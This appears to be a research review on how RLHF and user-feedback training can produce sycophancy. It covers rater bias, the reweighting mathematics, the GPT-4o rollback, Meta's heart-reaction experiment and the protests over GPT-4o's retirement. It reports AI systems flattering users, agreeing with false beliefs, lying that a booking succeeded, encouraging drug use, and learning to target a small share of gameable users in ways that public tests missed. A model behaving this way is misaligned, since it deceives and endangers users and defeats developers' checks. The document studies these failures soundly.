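A person's judgement may also change with her condition, regardless of how much time has passed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that annotators under prolonged strain, for instance after hours of reading about abuse or self-harm, come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If a strained annotator chose such a reply, then judged the same pair after a week's holiday and chose the more balanced one, she would seem to have chosen impulsively and then reconsidered, although exhaustion would have caused the difference.

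The paper illustrates how such a lean would get into the data. Suppose strain affects 20% of the ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply. An even split across all the ratings would then become 53 to 47 in favor of that reply. Hiring more people under the same conditions may not make the estimate much more precise, because people who share an employer, a schedule and a queue of distressing material tend to err in the same direction. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data hold about as much information as 48 independent raters would provide.

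These numbers are assumptions, and the paper contains no data from raters. Most of the evidence for strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot replies. Of the paper's five predictions, the one that tests the idea most directly is that annotators should prefer unconditional validation more the longer they have spent on distressing content. Only the companies and their contractors hold the records needed to check this.

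Outsiders can run the paper's proposed pilot study. It would count validating phrases and similar features in answers from three successive versions of one open model, Tülu 3, using 50 prompts in each of four categories, from bereavement to plain factual questions. This would only check whether the measurements work, because GPT-4o, rather than strained human annotators, rated the new comparisons used to train that model. The paper suggests establishing a cause by having people rate responses under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions, which would need ethical review.

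### The missing experiment

None of these studies asked the same people about the same pair of replies before reading them, just after reading them, and again much later. None varied what people knew independently of when they judged. An experiment that did both could distinguish the explanations that immediate ratings mix together.

Student essays would work well for testing whether people judge the same response differently later. Suppose each participant submits a draft without knowing the mark an examiner has already given it. A chatbot writes an encouraging reply and a frank one. Because the mark already exists, the experimenters can reveal it at any stage or withhold it.

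One group would choose on Monday, from one-line descriptions, which reply to receive on Tuesday. A second group would choose from the same descriptions but get the reply at once. Neither group would have read the replies before choosing, so the groups would differ only in how soon they feel pleased or hurt. A third group would read both replies and rate them immediately, as raters usually do, and a fourth would read both and judge them a month later. Half of each group would see the examiner's mark before choosing. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a student who immediately picks encouragement without knowing her mark.

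| Explanation | Choice in advance | Choice on the spot | Judgement a month later | Effect of seeing the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Frank | Encouraging | Frank | None |
| Missing information | Encouraging | Encouraging | Encouraging | Frank at every date |
| Changed taste | Encouraging | Encouraging | Frank | None |
| Settled taste for comfort | Encouraging | Encouraging | Encouraging | None |
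| Noise | Either | Either | Either | None |

The month-later entry for present bias is the least certain, because the formula covers choices about the future, not how people judge the past. The advance choice therefore matters most for detecting present bias, but existing studies of chatbots leave it out. The later judgement is still useful because it shows whether delayed ratings recover what people wanted beforehand or introduce new errors.

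To measure noise, the experimenters would need some participants to repeat their choice within a few days, under otherwise identical conditions but with the replies in the opposite order. The month-later group should report what they have learned in the meantime, because they may have gained relevant information even without seeing the examiner's mark. Strack and Taubinsky's method of pricing each option in money paid far in the future would also help. Sessions should take place at random times of day, so that participants aren't consistently more tired for one kind of question.

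The essays also need to vary in how much the frank reply would help, because present bias reverses only choices that are fairly close. If every frank reply helped either very little or a great deal, the experiment would detect no present bias, however biased the students were.

Because ratings are noisy, such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose half the students would really prefer the frank reply on the spot and 60% would in advance. If people pick their favourite only 80% of the time, as the three-day test suggests, the observed shares will be 50% and 56%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the experimenters would need about 1,100 people in each group, or nearly 9,000 for four groups with and without the mark, about two and a half times as many as Kirk and colleagues recruited for their two trials. Having each student judge several essays would reduce the number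 needed.

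## Whether training strengthens what raters reward

A slight preference for praise among raters matters little if the trained model has the same slight preference, but a great deal if training magnifies it. People who write that training "amplifies" flattery may mean that the model copies its raters, so that if 73% of users in the caterer's position choose praise, it praises about 73% of such plans. They may mean that it favors praise more than the raters do and praises nearly every plan. Or they may mean that it also flatters in situations nobody rated, such as by agreeing with a patient who is mistaken about a drug. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

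Even exact copying would serve people poorly. The model would hand out praise and frankness by chance, not according to who wanted which.

### How optimisation changes the odds

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when a model exceeds its raters. If training finds the best possible solution to the usual objective, with its penalty for straying, the new model is a reweighted version of the old one:

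$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model writes response y to prompt x, r is the reward model's score, η is the optimisation pressure, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta r}$, so high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

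Suppose the starting model flatters the caterer in 30% of its replies. The reward model scores praise one point above frankness, as it would after learning from raters who choose praise 73% of the time. Training multiplies the starting odds of praise, 30 to 70, by $e^{\eta}$. The model then flatters 54% of the time at η = 1, matches the raters' 73% at about η = 1.85, and reaches 90% at η = 3.

The table shows how the result depends on the starting model, with the gap still at 1.

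| Flattery before training | At η = 1 | At η = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 30% | 54% | 90% |
| 50% | 73% | 95% |

A model that starts at 50% copies its raters exactly at η = 1, because the reweighting formula then gives the same answer as the Bradley-Terry formula. This match is a coincidence of the starting rate and the value of η, and nothing in the method holds η at 1. The reward model estimates the gap in scores from how often raters disagree, but the optimiser then pushes the model towards high scores, not towards the proportions in the data.

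Smaller gaps need more pressure to have the same effect. Agreement had a gap of about 0.36 in two public datasets. With that gap, flattery would rise from 30% to 38% at η = 1, 56% at η = 3 and 94% at η = 10. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* set the penalty to 0.04 in one experiment, which would mean an even higher η of 25 if the formula applied exactly. It probably doesn't, because training runs usually stop well before reaching the best possible solution.

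### When flattery rises and when it falls

The main theorem covers any feature g of a reply, such as one that equals 1 for praise and 0 for frankness. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes its average by

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_0\!\big(g,\; e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive when the starting model's flattering replies tend to have large weights. So training makes flattery more common if it correlates with high scores, even if raters were rewarding something else, such as better writing.

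For a feature that a reply either has or lacks, the right-hand side becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where p is the share of flattering replies before training, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ among them, and $m_0$ is the same average among frank replies. In the caterer's case at η = 1, this is 0.21 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or 0.24, which takes flattery from 30% to 54%.

If the starting model never flatters, p(1 − p) is zero and training doesn't make it start, because there are no flattering replies to reweight. Shapira and colleagues infer that a biased reward has little effect on a model that is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. But the table shows that if a model starts out flattering 1% of the time, flattery stays rare only when optimization pressure is light.

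With light training, the change is roughly η × p(1 − p) × the difference in average score between flattering and frank replies, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. At η = 0.1, that is about 2 percentage points for the caterer. A developer who plans only light training can therefore predict the direction of the change from the sign of this gap.

When η is large, the average score can be a poor guide to which replies training strengthens, because $e^{\eta r}$ grows so fast that a few extreme scores dominate. Suppose praise always scores 1. Nineteen out of twenty frank replies score 0, but the twentieth finds the missing staff costs, suggests workable prices and scores 3. Praise averages 1 and frank replies average 0.15, and at η = 1 flattery rises from 30% to 37% of replies. At η = 3 it drops to 2%, because the rare excellent reply has a weight of about 8,100, compared with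 20 for praise.

The reversal can also go the other way. If frank replies always score 1, and one compliment in twenty is charming enough to score 3 while the rest score 0, flattery falls to 24% at η = 1 and then climbs to 90% at η = 3. A developer who tested the model after light training would see an improvement that heavier training would undo.

A similar theorem holds for best-of-N sampling, except that only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 10. If every flattering reply outscores every frank one, the system returns a frank reply only when all N drafts are frank. The share of flattering replies then rises from 30% with one draft to 51% with two, 76% with four and 94% with eight. In practice the scores of flattering and frank replies overlap, so the rise is slower.

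### How raters' choices produce the gap

The reward model learns the gap only from comparisons between a reply that agrees and one that corrects. For these mixed comparisons, Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic:

$$B(x) = \text{average of } \ln \frac{P(\text{agreeing reply wins})}{P(\text{correcting reply wins})}$$

If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the data is unlimited, the difference in average score equals B. When praise wins 73% of the time in every pair, B is ln(73/27), or about 1. When the choices don't fit the formula, a positive B still guarantees a positive difference if B is large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

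B can be negative even when flattering replies win most comparisons with frank ones. Suppose nine out of ten flattering replies are tasteful and win 60% of the time, while the tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1% of the time. Flattering replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.09 because the rare heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. Very light training would therefore reduce flattery slightly.

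At η = 1, however, flattery in this example rises from 30% to 37%. Training nearly eliminates the gushing replies and makes the tasteful ones more common. Raters who punish only blatant flattery may therefore teach a model to flatter tastefully.

B describes what raters choose, not why, so the theorems don't make present bias a more likely explanation of those choices. They do imply that even a weak present bias could matter. The same mathematics would apply if an AI judge with a rubric that favours agreement replaced the human raters.

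### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user adds a wrong guess to a factual question, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and prompts in which the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the replies.

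On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The share was slightly larger for "Are you sure?" challenges and similar for all three reward models. As Shapira and colleagues say, this is a substantial fraction, given that the user was supposed to be wrong. But on the other 60 to 70% of prompts, the correcting replies scored higher, so optimisation on those prompts should make a model more truthful.

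Part of the tilt may reflect something other than agreement. The supportive instructions probably also made the tone more encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

They then tested the predicted direction of change by splitting the prompts by the sign of the gap and applying best-of-N sampling to replies from a different language model. As N grew, agreement became more common where the gap was positive and less common where it was negative. This result partly follows from the test's design, because they used the same reward model to measure the gap and choose the winning replies. But they measured the gap on replies written to instructions and sampled from replies written without them, so the test shows that a gap measured on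 the first kind also predicts the direction of change in the second.

The researchers also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. They compared only one pair of models, and the result does not fully agree with the finding that most prompts tilted towards correction. A few large gaps could outweigh many small ones, or the model may have trained on a reward with a stronger tilt.

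### A flat result at Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test on a reward model much closer to those behind a commercial chatbot and found almost no change. They studied disempowering replies, which put a user's beliefs, moral judgement or actions at risk. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited such a reply, for example by having the user ask the chatbot to confirm a claim. The researchers kept the 360 in which a smaller model, when instructed to give disempowering replies, did so most reliably.

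Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of these prompts, and Opus labelled each reply as disempowering or not. A reward model about the size of Sonnet 4.5, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best of N replies. The share of picked replies that were disempowering did not change substantially as N increased.

Weak selection pressure is unlikely to explain this, because choosing the best of 32 replies should reveal even a modest preference if it is consistent. The researchers also simulated one reward model that always picked disempowering replies when it could and another that always avoided them. These simulations showed how far selection could have moved the result in either direction.

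Averaging is a more plausible explanation. Suppose a model starts at 50% on every prompt, and the reward gap is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. At η = 1, the rate rises to 73% on the first half and falls to 27% on the second, so the average stays at 50%. Shapira and colleagues would have seen much less movement if they had not split their prompts by the sign of the gap. Sharma and colleagues did not split theirs, so their flat line could be the average of large shifts in both directions. They themselves suggest that the reward model sometimes preferred disempowering replies to available alternatives.

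The behaviour was also different. A reply that tells a user to leave her partner counts as disempowering if she asked the chatbot to decide for her, even if she was hoping for the opposite advice. Raters who like agreement do not necessarily like being told what to do. Anthropic's reward model may also be better than small public ones, or its training data may have included fewer ratings from people judging replies about their own affairs.

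Noise in the labels would hide part of any real preference. The researchers found replies that had different labels but no apparent difference between them. In other cases, the grader gave different labels to replies with identical advice because one of them added something like "but you know best".

The result seems hard to reconcile with the same paper's thumbs-up data, in which risky conversations had high approval. Either those clicks did not show a preference for such replies over the alternatives, or other parts of the reward model's training offset that preference.

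### What happened in actual training

A control condition in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives the clearest example of training that makes a model more biased than its labels. The researchers took thousands of two-choice questions designed to trigger reasoning errors and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels in the usual way, then used it to train Mistral-7B, a small open model.

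Before training, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After training on labels from raters who were right in a quarter of cases, it chose correctly only 1.8% of the time on questions it had not seen before. With labels split evenly, the figure was 47.9%, so the drop came from the imbalance in the labels and not from training itself. A choice between A and B is much simpler than a conversation, but the result matches what the reweighting formula predicts for strong pressure.

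Evidence from ordinary chatbots is less clear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from the raw model to the released one, on multiple-choice questions. In some tests, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In others, the user objected after the model answered.

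Every raw model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. Human ratings can't have caused this, because developers had not yet trained these models on any. But when the user wrote "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the raw models mostly kept their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had been unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of the ones they had been most confident in.

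This habit appeared once models were trained on example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in one family, Tülu 3, and increased it in another, OLMo 2. These results are consistent with a theory in which preference training strengthens or weakens a habit depending on whether the particular reward favors it. However, they provide little evidence about human raters, because GPT-4o supplied the new comparisons for Tülu 3.

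Yang and colleagues had found the opposite for raw models, which in their tests gave up correct answers more readily than any later version. Yao and colleagues point out that raw models have not learned to hold a conversation, and that researchers test them in conversation in different ways. They had to leave out the raw OLMo 2 model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The effect of preference training itself is better established, and both studies found that it can make models either more or less likely to give up correct answers.

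Counting how often a model changes its answer can also hide what training does. Yao and colleagues found that later training made models' preferred answers lead the runner-up by two to twenty times as much. A model with a larger lead changes its answer less often even when the user's claim shifts its preferences just as much, so it may look less sycophantic for that reason alone.

### Warmth and accuracy

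If training makes a model warmer than its raters asked for, the consequences outside the rated conversations depend on what else changes with warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested for such changes in five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained the models to imitate the rewrites.

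The trained models made more mistakes on questions that had nothing to do with warmth:

| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

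Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. The researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test, so they had not simply become less capable. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

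These results are the best evidence that training a model to have a pleasing manner can make it less accurate on questions outside the training data. But the models learned by imitating examples rather than optimising a reward, and no rater took part in the training, so the experiment tests only whether warmth leads to error. The evidence that raters' preferences lead to warmth comes from other work, such as the finding that preferred replies contain more emotional validation, and no single experiment has tested both steps.

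Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between warmth and inaccuracy. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may learn the link from human writing. Or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training, and the new training may have brought that out. Another possibility is that the rewriting made some messages less accurate, which the researchers could have missed because they compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals.

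The choice of training examples may matter as much as warmth. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training also made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers, although Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such effect on a test of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the training data so that disagreeable users received warm, calming replies, and report that this lessened the problem. If the same were true of sycophancy, developers could keep models warm by training them on examples of kind disagreement. The overselling that shopping chatbots learned from training on immediate approval also carried over only weakly to other tasks, so a habit learned in one setting need not spread to all others.

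### Penalising agreement

Developers who can't change their raters can still change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any reply that agrees with a user's false belief:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y)$$

A equals 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and the penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing agreement is

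$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\eta} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the caterer example, the penalty λ is 1 at any pressure η, which equals the lead that praise had, and flattery stays at 30%. In the example with the rare charming compliment, the formula gives no penalty at η = 1 and a penalty of about 1 at η = 3, so a developer who increases the pressure has to recalculate the penalty.

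The penalty lowers the score of every agreeing reply by the same amount, so better-written ones still score higher than worse-written ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. The correction is therefore modest, and if the starting model already flatters too much, the trained model will too.

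The hard part is calculating A. A person or program has to recognise that the caterer's plan rests on an unstated false belief and that a reply endorses it. If the system penalised all agreement, the model would learn to contradict users who are right. A model trained with the penalty may also find ways to agree that the detector misses, such as mentioning only the facts that suit the user. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but they have not trained a model with their own formula.

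The penalty also does not apply to flattery that involves no false belief. The woman waiting for her biopsy results would still get the comforting reply, since both of her options were accurate. Defenders of on-the-spot choice would count that as an advantage, but someone worried about present bias would not, because a user can be present-biased about true compliments as well as false ones.

### Discounting suspect comparisons

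*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* intervenes earlier, when the reward model learns from raters. An AI judge reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The reward model then fits a modified Bradley-Terry formula in which every comparison has its own weight w:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

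The larger of two experiments used a threshold θ of 0.4 and set k, which controls how sharply the weight falls, to 30. With these values, a choice with D = 0.3 gets a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the method nearly discards suspect comparisons.

Suppose three raters choose praise for the catering plan and one chooses frankness. Ordinary training gives praise a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the judge rates the choices of praise as more suspect, assigning them D = 0.5 and the choice of frankness D = 0.3, the best fit instead gives frankness a lead of about 2.6.

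The reweighted model scored 67.6% on the questions where the ordinary model had scored 1.8% and the untrained model 42.4%. It still scored 53.5% when there were five biased labels for every correct one. Accuracy on a separate test of common misconceptions barely changed.

This success depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the method added over 80 points compared with ordinary training. For the four types where it was close to guessing, the gain was at most 1 point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its answers tended to be reversed.

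The weights depend on which answer the rater chose as well as on whether the question is tempting. When the researchers let the judge consider only the question, the benefit disappeared. In effect, the reward model learns the judge's opinion of which answers are biased. That works for puzzles with a right answer, where recognising the biased option is nearly the same as knowing the correct one. In the caterer's case, the judge sees only that she picked praise, so it would give that choice the same low weight whatever her reason. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. Their raters were simulated, so nobody yet knows how the method would treat real opinions about chatbot replies.

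### Raters who judge their own conversations

Changing who does the rating might reduce the bias before it reaches the reward model. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate replies to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do. They reason that the person who wrote a prompt is the most likely to share its mistakes. The caterer who forgot the cost of staff in her plan is likely to overlook it again when she compares the replies, but an independent rater might notice it.

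They have not tested this. A developer could test it by asking both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers to rate the same pairs of replies, then comparing B for the two groups. Using strangers might not remove the whole bias, since they can also favour a reply because it sounds supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief.

Present bias predicts the same difference between authors and strangers, because only the author enjoys the praise. To tell the explanations apart, the test would need to include some plans whose flaws the authors know about. If those authors still chose praise more often than strangers did, shared mistakes could not be the cause, and the likelier reason would be that they enjoyed the praise.

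## What happened when user approval was used to train deployed assistants

Companies have trained assistants on users' ratings of their own conversations, and these users are the raters most exposed to present bias. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

### The GPT-4o update

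OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Late on Sunday the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

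OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to ChatGPT separately, then combine them into an update. During reinforcement learning, they score the model's replies on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so the company thinks the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

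OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the new version despite the testers' doubts because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

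The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in keeping conversations going and validating people, but the company gave more weight to the performance metrics.

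The reporters also found that the rollback only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called recent versions, including that one, too sycophantic.

### How much of this was present bias

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Someone who believes raters are present-biased would have made the same diagnosis. But OpenAI published no evidence that the people who pressed thumbs-up later thought worse of those replies. It also published no ablation, a set of training runs that each leave out one change, so outsiders can't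 tell how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up ratings.

The second account suggests a mechanism that doesn't require raters to be biased. Suppose the primary signal scores praise for the catering plan half a point below frankness. By the reweighting formula in the previous section, training at η = 3 then cuts flattery from 30% of replies to 9%. If the developers now give 40% of the total weight to a new signal that scores both replies the same, the primary signal counts for less, the combined gap shrinks to 0.3 points, and training cuts flattery only to 15%. If users' taste for flattery makes the new signal score praise one point higher than frankness, flattery rises to 37%.

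The people who liked HH in the A/B test were probably mostly different from the company's most vocal users, who were complaining about it within two days of launch. Two days is also not long for advice to go wrong, so the complaints are weak evidence that users changed their minds. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. That user already knew the idea was bad, so the praise neither pleased nor misled them.

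Others may have noticed the flattery only after seeing enough of it. The caterer may believe a chatbot the first time it calls her plan brilliant, but once it has said the same about five other plans, she knows the compliment means nothing. Her opinion of the first reply would then fall because she had lacked information about the chatbot when she first judged it, not because of present bias.

The reported figures on return visits are also evidence against the idea that developers only need to wait longer before they measure approval. A person who comes back the next day has had a night to reconsider, and HH did well on that measure too. But people can return to a product without endorsing it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of platforms, people keep coming back to a product that serves them worse, as long as it is still slightly better than nothing.

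### A live test with heart reactions

Researchers at Meta have published the kind of comparison that OpenAI did not. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million examples, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on comparisons by expert annotators, and differed only in the weight given to hearts during training. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

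| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Heart reactions from users increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and it sometimes scored justified refusals lower because people rarely give hearts to replies that refuse their requests.

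Goodbyes rose largely because of how people use hearts, and the rise had little to do with what users wanted. People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. As a result, the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, so training on approval evidently doesn't always make a chatbot harder to leave.

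Han and colleagues generally found that the two rewards were positively correlated, so the fall in helpfulness does not show that users reward unhelpful replies. They attribute the trade-off to a limited optimisation budget, in which optimising more for hearts leaves less for everything else. This resembles OpenAI's explanation that its new signals had weakened the primary one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they seemed to track longer-term satisfaction. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. However, someone who likes the chatbot from the start will probably give more hearts and return more often, whether or not its replies help her. The researchers did not measure sycophancy or ask anyone to re-evaluate an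 earlier reply.

### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explored how badly such training could go. The researchers trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in four settings where they expected problems. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, another language model rated them as a user might, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated ones.

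| Setting | What tended to earn good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning an error that the user couldn't see | To lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
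| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree with even extreme views |

The starting model had gone through safety training and mostly behaved well, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues list myopia among the reasons why real users might give such ratings, along with a liking for validation, limited knowledge of what the chatbot has done, and deliberate sabotage. Their settings mix these causes. The traveller who praises a failed booking lacks information, and a β of 1 would not help her. The setting with the risky first step is closer to the concern about timing. It shows that even a delayed rating can come too early, because the simulated user rates the chatbot after acting on its advice and enjoying the result, but before the unpleasant consequences arrive.

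Real people who ask for help with a drug habit would often prefer difficult truths, so the researchers also tried making only some users "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. In the therapy setting, the chatbot saw a short description of each user. When 2% of users were gameable, it learned to recognise them from these descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

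A company would struggle to notice this. If the chatbot misbehaved with every gameable user and nobody else, a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and an A/B test would show satisfied users.

The attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but it backfired in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage people from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

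Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the models' scores on these tests but didn't make them much less harmful in the therapy setting. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. These results suggest that such tests need to include the kinds of user a model might single out.

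The simulated users are the obvious weakness, because the researchers designed them to reward harmful replies. The researchers acknowledge that the setting with risky first steps is unrealistic. They cite the user study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar things happen with real people, but later work has cast doubt on part of that study. In its live test with real people, Meta found cheerfulness and misplaced goodbyes, but it did not check whether a small number of vulnerable users were being manipulated.

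There is reason to think such a minority exists. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. They also report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that validation can be dangerous for some people, but they do not show that the model had learned from its ratings to target them.

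### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

Many users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model, on August 7, 2025, which is not what we would expect if they had come to regret GPT-4o's flattery. They campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users protested again, partly because the newer model seemed cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

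Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A creative professional called the loss of GPT-4o a huge blow to business. Many objected mainly to having no choice, and some of them complained that they had paid to be able to pick a model.

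For a larger study of the protest, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. About 40% of the intelligible posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each post could count towards two categories.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
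| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11% |

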